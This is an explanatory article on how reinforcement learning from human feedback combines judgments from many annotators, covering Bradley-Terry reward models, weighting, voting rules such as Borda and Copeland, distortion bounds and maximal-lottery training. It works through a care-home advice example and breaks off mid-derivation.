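# Combining Feedback from Many Teachers into One Student Model: Equal Votes, Weighted Votes and Whose Values Result

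## How several teachers train one student model

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. At this stage the model does little besides complete text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which completed an unfinished sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name and then continued with calendar entries and fragments of legislation. Further training turns the model into an assistant, and much of that training relies on judgements. Someone compares two responses to the same question and picks the better one, and many thousands of these picks together shape how the finished model answers.

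The judges, who may be people or other AI models, are the *teachers*, and the model they shape is the *student*. A student's teachers together form its *pool*. They often disagree. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, two of the hired teachers chose the same response only about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Training needs a single target, so some rule has to settle each conflict. Often nobody chooses that rule, and it simply comes with the mathematics of the training method. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues point out that the usual method assumes all the judgements reflect one true standard of quality. When developers apply it to people with different standards, they combine those people's preferences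 in a way that is hard to inspect.

### From comparisons to a trained student

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is now only part of the training that follows text prediction. Lambert lists it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, and describes RLHF as the way to teach qualities that are hard to quantify. Teachers also disagree most readily about these qualities.

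The procedure starts by sampling several responses from the student to the same question. Suppose a user asks whether to move a parent into a care home. The student picks its words partly at random, so its responses can differ. Response A recommends a course of action, Response B sets out considerations and leans towards one option, and Response C declines to advise.

Each teacher then sees two of the responses and records which is better. This record is called a *comparison*. A single teacher sees only a small sample of the endless possible responses. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast this with an election, where every voter can rank every candidate on a fixed list. Unlike votes in an election, the teachers' comparisons must also produce scores for responses that have not yet been generated.

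That score comes from a *reward model*, a second network, often a copy of the student with its output changed from words to a single number. To fit it, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the most common one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the chance that a teacher prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

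The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probability.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. This is done by minimising a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the current scores match the data. For one comparison in which a teacher preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻, the loss is −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)). It is near zero when y⁺ scores well above y⁻, and it grows steadily as y⁻ scores further above y⁺. Teachers who disagree pull the scores in opposite directions. If 60 teachers prefer one response and 40 the other, and nothing else bears on the pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 60%,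 which means a score gap of log(60/40), or about 0.4.

A gap of 0.4 could come from 100 teachers split firmly 60 to 40, or from 100 identical teachers who each choose the same response six times in ten. The formula doesn't record which teacher preferred which response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that conflict between them is noise around a common truth.

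Last, the student trains against the reward model. It produces responses to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning, a family of methods for making rewarded behaviour more frequent, shifts the student's parameters towards higher scores. The scores are accurate only for responses that resemble the ones the teachers saw, and a student trained on score alone drifts out of that range. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

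$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where x is a prompt, y a response, π the student and π_ref its starting version. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The value of β affects minorities in the pool, although engineers choose it for other reasons. At the optimum, the student's probability for each response is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). Suppose the teachers again split 60–40 and the student starts out giving each response equally often. With β at 1, it ends up giving the favoured response 60% of the time, in line with the teachers. With β at 0.1, the odds of the favoured response grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, about 58, and the student gives it about 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn that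 this effect can turn aggregation flaws that look minor in the scores into large ones in the student's behaviour.

A variant called direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues observed that the formula linking scores to the best student also works backwards. It gives an implied score for any response, namely β times the logarithm of the ratio between the student's present and starting probabilities for it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Putting that score into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

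$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right),$$

which a computer can minimise by adjusting the student directly. This saves a network and the reinforcement learning loop. The comparisons enter through the same logistic function as before, so the conflicts between teachers remain.

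### Where the weights enter

The fitting step has room for a weight on each teacher. Let D_i be the comparisons from teacher i, n_i their number, and L_i the average loss over them. The general weighted loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, L_i(\theta), \qquad L_i(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{(x,\,y^{+},\,y^{-})\in D_i} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^{+}) - r_\theta(x,y^{-})\big),$$

where θ stands for the reward model's parameters and w_i is the weight of teacher i. Doubling w_i has the same effect as hiring a second teacher who makes identical comparisons. Setting it to zero dismisses the teacher.

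Equal weighting gives every teacher the same w_i. Ordinary pooled training instead treats every comparison alike, which amounts to setting w_i = n_i in this formula, so a teacher who submitted 2,000 comparisons counts a hundred times as much as one who submitted 20. Small technical decisions can also act as weights. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and each ranking yields one comparison per pair of responses, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36. To save computation and keep the reward model from overfitting (memorising its examples), OpenAI's team processed all the pairs from a ranking together. They also divided the pairs' combined contribution by the number of pairs, so a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four.

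Researchers already use weighted losses of this form, with a weight on each comparison. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on training coding agents, gives each comparison between two attempts at a task its own weight. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) computes a weight for each training pair so that a retrained reward model relies less on surface cues. Weighting a teacher is the special case in which all of that teacher's comparisons get the same weight.

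Every scheme for combining teachers sets w_i, the pool, or how votes are counted before fitting. Votes can be counted when several teachers judge the same pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models trained on the share of teachers on each side with those trained only on the *majority label*, the verdict of the larger side. Under majority labels, a 55–45 split and a 95–5 split produce identical training data. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments deliberately use majority labels. Even without a separate counting step, the Bradley-Terry fit itself behaves like a known voting rule. Often a pair has only one judgment, as with most of the InstructGPT comparisons, which were each judged by a single contractor because of cost.

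### Who the teachers are

The teachers are usually contract annotators, people whom a developer pays to judge responses. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists the choices a developer must make about them, including how many to hire, what qualifications to require, whether to draw them at random, and whether to remove those who give too many unexpected answers. He finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons for these choices, or none, and seldom make clear whether annotators stand in for the developers, supply evidence, or hold some authority of their own. OpenAI's pool for InstructGPT had about 40 members, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The company selected them partly for agreement with its own researchers, so the researchers' judgements influenced whose feedback was used.

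Developers turn to people with credentials for specialised material. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) used a team of six experts to grade role-play data. But experts can still disagree, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health, traces disagreement among expert evaluators to the frameworks and norms they work from.

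Ordinary users also judge model responses. Lambert describes Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a platform where users compare responses from two anonymous models. He mentions it as a way of evaluating models, but user feedback is also used in training. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) expected costs to push companies towards free data from their users, with a risk of bias and deliberate sabotage.

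AI models can also judge responses. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), one model judged 2,400 responses to legal questions, and three other models then judged them again. The preferred response stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and flipped in 1.2%. That is well above the 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors, but the tasks are hardly comparable, since one of the legal criteria was whether the supplied documents support a response's claims, which has a correct answer.

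People and models also work together, as in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). In its early experiments, when the training data contained pairs with opposite preferences, the reward models tended to pick up on irrelevant features such as text format. Conflict between teachers in any mixed pool may therefore not average out, and the reward model may end up scoring something that nobody meant to teach.

### Errors and value disagreements

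How teachers should be weighted depends on why they disagree. If a summary of a long document gets a crucial fact wrong, one teacher may notice and mark it down, while another misses the mistake and prefers the summary because it reads well. The second teacher has made an *error*, a departure from an answer that is correct whatever the teachers think. Such errors are common. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. Giving careless teachers less weight helps with this kind of disagreement.

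In the care home case, by contrast, one teacher thinks that an assistant should answer when someone asks it for advice. Another thinks that a machine has no business settling such a matter for a family, though it may help them think. Both have read the responses carefully and neither has a fact wrong, so they would still disagree if they had more time or information. This is a *value disagreement*, a difference that would remain even if none of the teachers made an error.

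A careless teacher and a teacher with an unpopular view look alike in the data, because both make comparisons that differ from other people's. A rule that gives less weight to teachers who often disagree with the rest will therefore reduce the influence of both. If most teachers missed a mistake in a summary, the rule will also reduce the influence of the one who caught it.

Attempts to separate errors from real disagreements have so far only partly succeeded. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* filters out logically inconsistent annotations as errors and keeps differences of degree, as when one teacher grades a pair of responses "good" and "normal" and another grades them "good" and "bad". Those two teachers still agree on which response is better. The care-home teachers disagree about that, so the distinction doesn't help with their case. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds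 ambiguity and differing interpretation to the causes of disagreement, and treats aggregation as determining which interpretations reach the student.

Some answers have no preference behind them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, then answered differently when asked again. In the paper's data, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Testing teachers for consistency has an advantage over testing them for agreement, because a teacher with a firm minority view can pass. But it doesn't detect when teachers interpret a question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one teacher may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and each will apply that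 reading with perfect consistency. Fixing this requires a clearer question rather than different weights.

The care-home question is a convenient test for any scheme. Suppose that 100 teachers rank the three responses, and assume for now that they have all read carefully and that no answer key exists. Fifty-five rank A first, B second and C last because they want a recommendation and would take a hedged one over none. The other 45 rank B first, C second and A last because they welcome help with the decision but would rather the assistant declined than told the family what to do. Response A has the most first places, but 45 teachers rank it last, while nobody ranks B last. The rankings alone don't determine which of the two the student should favour, because that also depends on the rule used to combine them.

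## What equal weighting does to disagreement

Even if the developer in the care-home case gives all 100 teachers the same weight, the developer still needs a rule for counting their votes, and different rules pick different responses. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has a long record of results about such rules. In the past few years, researchers have applied many of these results to reward models.

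With only two options, the choice of rule is easy. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions for a fair vote. The rule must give a result, which may be a tie, for every possible set of votes. The result must stay the same if two voters exchange ballots. It must switch if the two options exchange names. If an option is tied or ahead, an extra vote for it must leave it the winner. Because voters are interchangeable, only the number of votes on each side can matter. When the numbers are equal, exchanging the names leaves the count unchanged but must reverse the result, so the result must be a tie. One more vote then breaks the tie, and further votes keep the winner ahead.

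If the student could only choose between A and B, May's theorem would settle the choice in favour of A, by 55 votes to 45. The theorem doesn't extend to three responses, because the majority preferences on separate pairs may not form a consistent ranking. If three teachers rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever response wins, a majority would have preferred another one. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, and it can arise even when each teacher is consistent. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, cite a proof that with only three teachers the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

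The best-known general result is Arrow's impossibility theorem, which *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies to RLHF. The theorem covers rules that turn every possible set of rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences, and its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, then it makes one voter a dictator. A developer who wants equal votes therefore has to give up one of the other conditions, and developers who use the standard training method do so without deciding to.

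### The voting rule inside the Bradley-Terry fit

Developers who pool teachers' comparisons and fit a reward model to them are using the *Borda rule*, which ranks responses by how often teachers prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues set out the proof for an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score without affecting the others. The result as stated here also assumes that every pair of responses is compared equally often.

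Write p(y ≻ z) for the share of teachers who prefer response y to response z. For a single question, the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} p(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

Now raise the score of one response y slightly and leave the others alone. The loss falls a little for every teacher who prefers y to something else and rises a little for every teacher who prefers something else to y. Differentiating and collecting the terms gives

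$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = \sum_{z \neq y} \Big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - p(y \succ z)\Big].$$

Each bracket is the share of teachers that the model predicts will prefer y to z, minus the share that actually does. At the lowest point of the loss this slope is zero for every response, so

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} p(y \succ z).$$

The right-hand side is the response's Borda total, so the fitted scores reproduce how much each response wins overall, but not necessarily the result for any particular pair.

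The scores also put the responses in Borda order. Adding ½ to both sides, as if y had tied with itself, turns the left-hand side into F(r(y)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including y. F is the same function for every response and always increases with t, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a larger Borda total.

Halpern and colleagues trace the matching condition to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. The result also applies to DPO because DPO uses the same loss, with the implied score in place of the reward.

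In the care-home case, assume that each teacher judges all three pairs, although some teachers often submit far more comparisons than others. The 55 teachers who want a recommendation rank the responses A-B-C, and the other 45 rank them B-C-A.

| Response | Prefer it to A | Prefer it to B | Prefer it to C | Borda total | Fitted score (A set to 0) | Majorities won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, recommends | – | 55 | 55 | 1.10 | 0 | 2 |
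| B, weighs and leans | 45 | – | 100 | 1.45 | 0.53 | 1 |
| C, declines | 45 | 0 | – | 0.45 | −0.99 | 0 |

The Borda total for B is 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45. Borda's own method, which gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last, produces the same result multiplied by 100. Solving the matching condition puts B's score about 0.53 above A's and 1.52 above C's. Training therefore pushes the student towards B, although 55 of the 100 teachers prefer A to B.

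These scores imply that 63% of teachers prefer B to A (the actual share is 45%), 82% prefer B to C (actually 100%), and 73% prefer A to C (actually 55%). The model gets every pair wrong even though it matches all three totals. No set of scores could match every pair, because A's identical 55% majorities over B and C would require B and C to have equal scores, and every teacher prefers B to C.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with the same structure, in which five people rank colours. Three put blue first and red second, and the other two put red first and blue last. Red wins the Borda count by seven points to six, which the paper regards as a failure because most of the group prefer blue. Halpern and colleagues describe the case for the Borda rule, which is that it favours responses many people find acceptable and marks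 down divisive ones. For advice on moving a parent into care, that is a respectable reason to prefer B, which no teacher ranks last. The traditional objection is that the same tendency helps bland options. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency, alongside deliberate safety training, may partly explain why some models seem to give "the safe average" of possible answers. That is a prediction from the theory, and the effects of safety training and the Borda rule would be hard to tell apart in a finished model.

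The effect of a lead of 0.53 depends on the penalty strength β, as with the 60–40 split earlier. If the student starts by giving the three responses equally often and β is 1, it ends up giving B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%. If β is 0.1, the odds of B against A rise to about 200 to 1, and the student gives B more than 99% of the time. It then almost never gives a recommendation, which is what 55 of the teachers wanted.

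### Responses that nobody wants

Without C, the fit would reproduce the 55–45 vote and put A ahead of B by log(55/45), or 0.20. Adding C puts B ahead, because all 100 teachers prefer B to C and only 55 prefer A to C. Here the Borda rule breaks Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. It also gives teachers a reason to misreport, since the 55 could lower B's score by falsely ranking it last.

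The share of C in the data also matters. Suppose developers draw the two responses for each comparison independently, with A and B equally likely. Then B scores higher than A only if C makes up more than 10% of the responses drawn. Below that share, A scores higher, even though the teachers and their opinions are the same. Developers usually don't choose this share, because it depends on how often the untrained student declines to advise.

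Near-copies have the same effect. If the student tends to produce ten slightly different refusals for every recommendation, C in effect appears ten times. Halpern and colleagues expect this to happen often, since a language model concentrates on a few kinds of answer and rewords each one many times. They describe a fix by Procaccia and colleagues that weights each response by how much of the range of possible responses it represents, so that groups of near-copies count for less. The fix requires someone to choose a measure of how similar two responses are.

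Survey data partly show how often this would change a real result. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much different political groups valued each answer, and calculated Borda rankings under different sampling patterns. Changing how often each answer appeared could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. These figures don't carry over directly to chatbots, because survey questions offer a handful of fixed answers, while a chatbot has far more possible responses, many of them near-copies of each other.

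### Majority labels and a defence of pooled training

Suppose the developer trains on majority labels instead. In the care-home case, most teachers prefer A to B, A to C, and B to C. The derivation above still applies, with every share replaced by 1 or 0, so each response's total becomes the number of pairwise majorities it wins. Ranking by that number is the *Copeland rule*. A wins two majorities, B one and C none, so A replaces B as the highest-scoring response. The teachers and their weights are the same as before, and the result changed only because the developer converted the shares to majority labels, which many engineers would regard as data cleaning.

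These labels have no finite best fit. They never contradict one another, so widening the gaps between the scores always lowers the loss a little further. In practice, training stops at some point, or a small penalty on large scores limits them without changing their order. The size of A's lead then depends on when training stops or how large the penalty is, rather than on how many teachers prefer A. A student that trains hard against the resulting scores will nearly always give A, the response that 45 teachers rank last.

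Xiao and colleagues use the Copeland rule to explain why pooled training works well in practice even though it violates several standard conditions from social choice theory. One of these is *Condorcet consistency*, the requirement that a response which beats every other by majority should come first. They note that most training comparisons have only one judge, so each recorded preference is 1 or 0, just as a majority label is. Under that assumption, they prove that the fit does put such a response first whenever the data contain one.

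The proof concerns the recorded labels, however, and a single label may not match the majority view in the pool. Suppose a different teacher, drawn at random, judges each of the three care-home pairs. B always beats C. A beats both of the others about 30% of the time, and B beats both 45% of the time. In the remaining 25%, the labels form a cycle and the fit gives all three responses the same score. So A scores highest less often than B, even though a majority of the pool prefers A to each alternative. If a single teacher instead ranks all three responses, as the InstructGPT contractors did with their sets, the student learns that teacher's opinion, and A scores highest 55% of the time.

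A reward model also has to score responses to many similar questions with the same parameters. If a thousand families ask about care homes and one teacher judges each pair of responses, about 55% of the labels between recommending and weighing will favour recommending. A model that treats those questions alike is again fitted to the original split, and so follows the Borda rule. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of pooled training "largely incidental" and recommend majority labels if developers start paying for several judges per comparison. Halpern and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the practical success has come on tasks where evaluators largely agree. On such tasks, the Borda and Copeland rules usually pick the same response.

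### What comparisons leave out

The teachers' rankings don't show how much they care about the differences between responses. Suppose we could measure each teacher's satisfaction with each response on a scale from 0 to 1. The 55 might give A a 1, B a 0.9 and C a 0, while the 45 give B a 1, C a 0.9 and A a 0. Average satisfaction would then be 0.55 with A and about 0.95 with B. Or the 55 might give A a 1, B a 0.1 and C a 0, while the 45 care less and give B a 0.5, C a 0.45 and A a 0.4. The averages would then be 0.73 with A and 0.28 with B. Both sets of scores produce the rankings in the example, but the Borda rule picks the better response in the first case and the Copeland rule picks it in the second. The developer couldn't find out which case is real by collecting more rankings.

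A teacher who barely prefers A will sometimes choose B, while one who strongly prefers A almost never will, so repeated choices by the same teacher give some information about how strongly they feel. Pooling the choices without names loses that information, because the data look the same whether the teachers are firmly divided or all waver.

Shirali and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable when the comparisons are anonymous. If the pool contains at least two types of teacher, no method can reliably learn which response has the highest average value to them, however many comparisons it receives. Most practical methods can't even estimate how widely the teachers differ. In their example, one third of teachers strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, yet the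 standard fit ranks medium first. Medium summaries win only about 50.3% of their comparisons, compared with about 49.8% for the others, but strong optimization can make the student produce them consistently.

If developers know that the same person made two comparisons, they can estimate how much teachers vary and correct the fit, without learning who that person is. Shirali and colleagues also study the case where every type of teacher judges every pair. Training the student directly can then find the response with the highest average value, but with more than three types, any loss that does so must discard the comparisons on which the types disagree. Developers can instead train a separate reward model for each type and average the models' scores, but this takes more resources.

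They tested the effect on Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, with three simulated types of teacher who differed only in the response length they preferred. A reward model trained on anonymous comparisons agreed with the true average of the three on 89.6% of test pairs, while one trained on labels that all three types shared reached 93.9%. With DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. So in this simple setting, ignoring the teachers' identities lowered agreement by about four percentage points. Real teachers differ in more than one preference, and the groups they form are rarely equal in size.

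Averages from one experiment say little about the worst that can happen. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study that worst case with a measure called *distortion*. They give every user a value between 0 and 1 for each response, calculate the highest average value that any student could achieve, and divide it by the average value of the student that training actually produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users get a third of what they could have had. Users choose according to individual Bradley-Terry models, so that the chance of preferring y to z is

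$$\sigma\big(\eta\,[u(y) - u(z)]\big),$$

where u is the user's value and η measures how sharply choices follow values. (Gölz and colleagues write β for this quantity, which is unrelated to the penalty strength β above.)

If each user supplies a single comparison, every possible method has a worst-case distortion of at least

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

When η is 5, a user has a 99.3% chance of picking the best possible response over the worst, and the bound is about 2.5. Every training method then leaves some population of users with only about 40% of the achievable value. The bound gets worse as users become more decisive because a very decisive user chooses the same response whether the difference is slight or enormous, so the choices contain less information about how much is at stake.

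For large η, the Borda rule's worst-case distortion is at least about η, twice the minimum, and grows no faster than η². That result leaves out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the student must stay near its starting model, as in real training, the worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO grows at least exponentially in η. If developers also choose the two responses in each comparison jointly rather than independently, it has no limit for a given η. These worst cases are built to defeat the method and don't describe typical users, but they rule out any general guarantee that equal weighting serves people well on average.

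### When all the teachers agree

The Borda rule never reverses a unanimous preference. In the example, everyone prefers B to C, so B scores higher. The proof assumes that the reward model can score each response independently, but real reward models calculate scores from features that responses share. Changing one score therefore changes others, and the guarantee may not hold.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that the guarantee then fails. It studies reward models that describe each response by a list of numbers and score it with a weighted sum of them. Its example uses three original responses and a near-copy of each. Two camps of teachers rank the six in almost opposite orders, but both prefer one particular near-copy to its original. The fitted model still gives that original the higher score.

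This happens because the model has only two weights, and the large differences between the three originals mostly determine both. The first weight ends up positive, and the near-copy has slightly less of the first feature than its original. It has more of the second feature, but by an even smaller amount, so its score comes out lower. Correcting that error would mean changing the weights for all the other pairs too, and those pairs account for much more of the loss. This pair therefore has little influence on the result, even though the two camps agree completely about it.

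Majority labels don't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that when the score is a weighted sum of features, every rule that uses only the majority preference on each pair can reverse a unanimous preference. They design a variant of the Copeland rule that avoids this by making unanimous preferences a hard constraint. It is less clear how often ordinary reward models make this error. Developers usually train the features along with the weights, which gives the model more freedom than in the proof, though Halpern and colleagues report that later work extends the failure to richer models. Complete agreement is also rare in a large pool, so the practical concern is that a near-unanimous preference on a subtle point may be lost because the data contain many coarser disagreements.

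### Choosing without scores

Some researchers propose dropping the scores altogether. Their starting point is a voting rule called the *maximal lottery*, which chooses a set of probabilities for the responses instead of a single winner. Let M(y, z) be the share of teachers who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p,\; z \sim q}\big[M(y,z)\big] \ge 0.$$

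If we draw one response from the lottery p and another from any other lottery, teachers on average prefer the first at least as often as the second. Such a lottery always exists because it is the best strategy in a two-player game where each player picks a response and the payoff is the margin by which teachers prefer one response to the other. Each teacher's vote counts equally in that margin.

When one response beats each of the others by majority, as A does in the care-home case, the lottery always picks it. If the votes form a cycle, as with the three teachers who ranked A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the lottery picks each response a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues contrast this with a reward model, which should give all three responses the same score in a perfect cycle. Random variation in training will put one response slightly ahead, and optimization can then make it the student's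 standard answer.

No one could list every possible response and solve the game exactly, so *Nash learning from human feedback* approximates the solution with language models. Developers first train a model to predict which of two responses a teacher would prefer. The student then plays against other versions of itself, and training looks for

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

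the student whose responses do best against the strongest opponent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this procedure approximates a maximal lottery, and in controlled experiments they found that it followed majority preferences more reliably than standard RLHF.

Its best guarantee is on distortion, which Gölz and colleagues show is at worst about η/2 for large η. This matches the lower bound for every method that works from one comparison per user. Unlike the result for RLHF, the guarantee still holds when training keeps the student close to its starting point, whatever that starting point is and however developers sample the comparisons, though the benchmark is then the best student within the same distance. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* reaches a similar conclusion by studying formal properties. It proves that the penalty for moving away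 from the starting model improves these properties for the maximal lottery, while the Borda rule still violates important conditions with the penalty.

The guarantee covers the worst case over all populations, but the lottery can still give a poor result for a particular population. In the first set of satisfaction numbers above, where the 45 find A useless and the 55 would be nearly as happy with B, the lottery still gives A every time, and average satisfaction is 58% of the highest possible. The lottery also doesn't give groups influence in proportion to their size. If 51 of the 100 teachers prefer A, the student always gives A, and if two of those 51 switch to B, it always gives B.

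Exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that training against an opponent that keeps changing can make it hard for the student to settle. They propose a game in which one model answers first and a second model sees that answer and improves on it. In their experiments, the second model's answers beat those of both standard RLHF and Nash learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the links between these voting rules and model training as preprint-level work rather than settled practice.

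Pásztor and colleagues also object to the randomness. When no response has a majority over all the others, a student trained this way has to vary its answers even if developers remove the penalty. Two families who ask the same question about a parent could then get different advice, one a recommendation and the other a refusal, and neither would know that disagreement among the teachers was the cause.

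## Who is in the pool and how much each teacher counts

So far, the 100 teachers in the care-home example have split 55 to 45 and done equal amounts of work. In a real project, those figures depend on recruitment and scheduling. If the developer had advertised in a different country, or offered some teachers a second week of work, the split in the data might have been 40 to 60 with the same training code. Hiring and scheduling therefore act as weights, even when nobody thinks of them that way.

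### One comparison, one vote

Pooled training treats teachers equally only if they all submit the same number of comparisons. Suppose the 55 teachers who want a recommendation make 100 comparisons each, the other 45 make 50 each, and everyone divides their comparisons evenly among the three pairs of responses. The first group then supplies 5,500 of the 7,750 comparisons, or 71%.

That is enough to change the result. If s is the first group's share of the comparisons, response A's Borda total is 2s, because A wins only when a member of that group is judging. Response B always beats C and beats A when the second group is judging, so its total is 1 + (1 − s), or 2 − s. A therefore overtakes B when s passes two-thirds. At 71%, A has a total of 1.42 against 1.29 for B, and the fitted score for A is about 0.21 higher. If the penalty strength β is 0.1, the student gives A about eight times as often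 as B, whereas with equal workloads it gave B more than 99% of the time. The teachers' preferences are the same in both cases. About 1.64 times as many comparisons per person, rather than twice as many, would have been enough to put A ahead.

Dividing each teacher's loss by that teacher's number of comparisons undoes the change. In the general weighted loss given earlier, this means setting every w_i to the same value. The first group's share goes back to 55%, and B regains its lead of 0.53. The correction requires a record of who made each comparison, which many datasets lack. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) lists limited information about annotators, including their identifiers, among the gaps in existing feedback data.

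Whether teachers should get equal votes depends on why they disagree. If they share a single standard and differ only through random mistakes, each comparison is equally informative, and equal votes waste information by counting each comparison from the busiest teachers for less. Equal votes also magnify the mistakes of teachers who contribute little, since someone who made five comparisons and clicked carelessly on one has put a fifth of their vote behind a mistake. If teachers disagree about values, the case for equal votes is stronger, because another hundred comparisons from the same person show more precisely what that person wants but not that anyone else wants it.

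Unequal workloads are easy to find in real data. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. Everyone rated at least 20 comments, and only a small fraction rated more. That makes 538,100 ratings in total. The minimum of 20 per person accounts for about 346,000 of them, so the remaining 36% must have come from the small fraction who rated more.

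Quotas help, but they don't always equalize the number of comparisons each person contributes to training. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for six conversations with language models, and they released a balanced subset of the data because a few people had lost count. But the conversations were meant to last between two and ten turns. Participants rated up to four responses in the first turn, which gives up to six pairs, and two in each later turn, which gives one pair. A developer who turned all these ratings into comparisons would get up to seven from a two-turn conversation and up to 15 from a ten-turn one, so participants who had longer conversations would count for more.

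### How much influence a share of the labels gives

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a limiting case, each teacher's influence on the finished model equals that teacher's share of the labels.

They describe each response by a list of numerical features and assume that each person values a response by a weighted sum of them. Person n's weights form the vector θ_n. For a choice z between two responses, let α_z be the difference between their features. A model with parameters θ picks the first response with probability σ(α_z·θ). Its *impact* is

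$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z^{\top}\theta) - \tfrac12\big)\Big],$$

averaged over the choices the model faces in use. Multiplying this vector by θ_n gives the benefit that person n gets from the model, compared with tossing a coin for every choice. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for everyone, even if they answer some questions differently.

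The zero-slope condition that produced the Borda rule for the care-home responses here gives

$$\psi(\hat{\theta}) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[(\mu_z - \tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\big],$$

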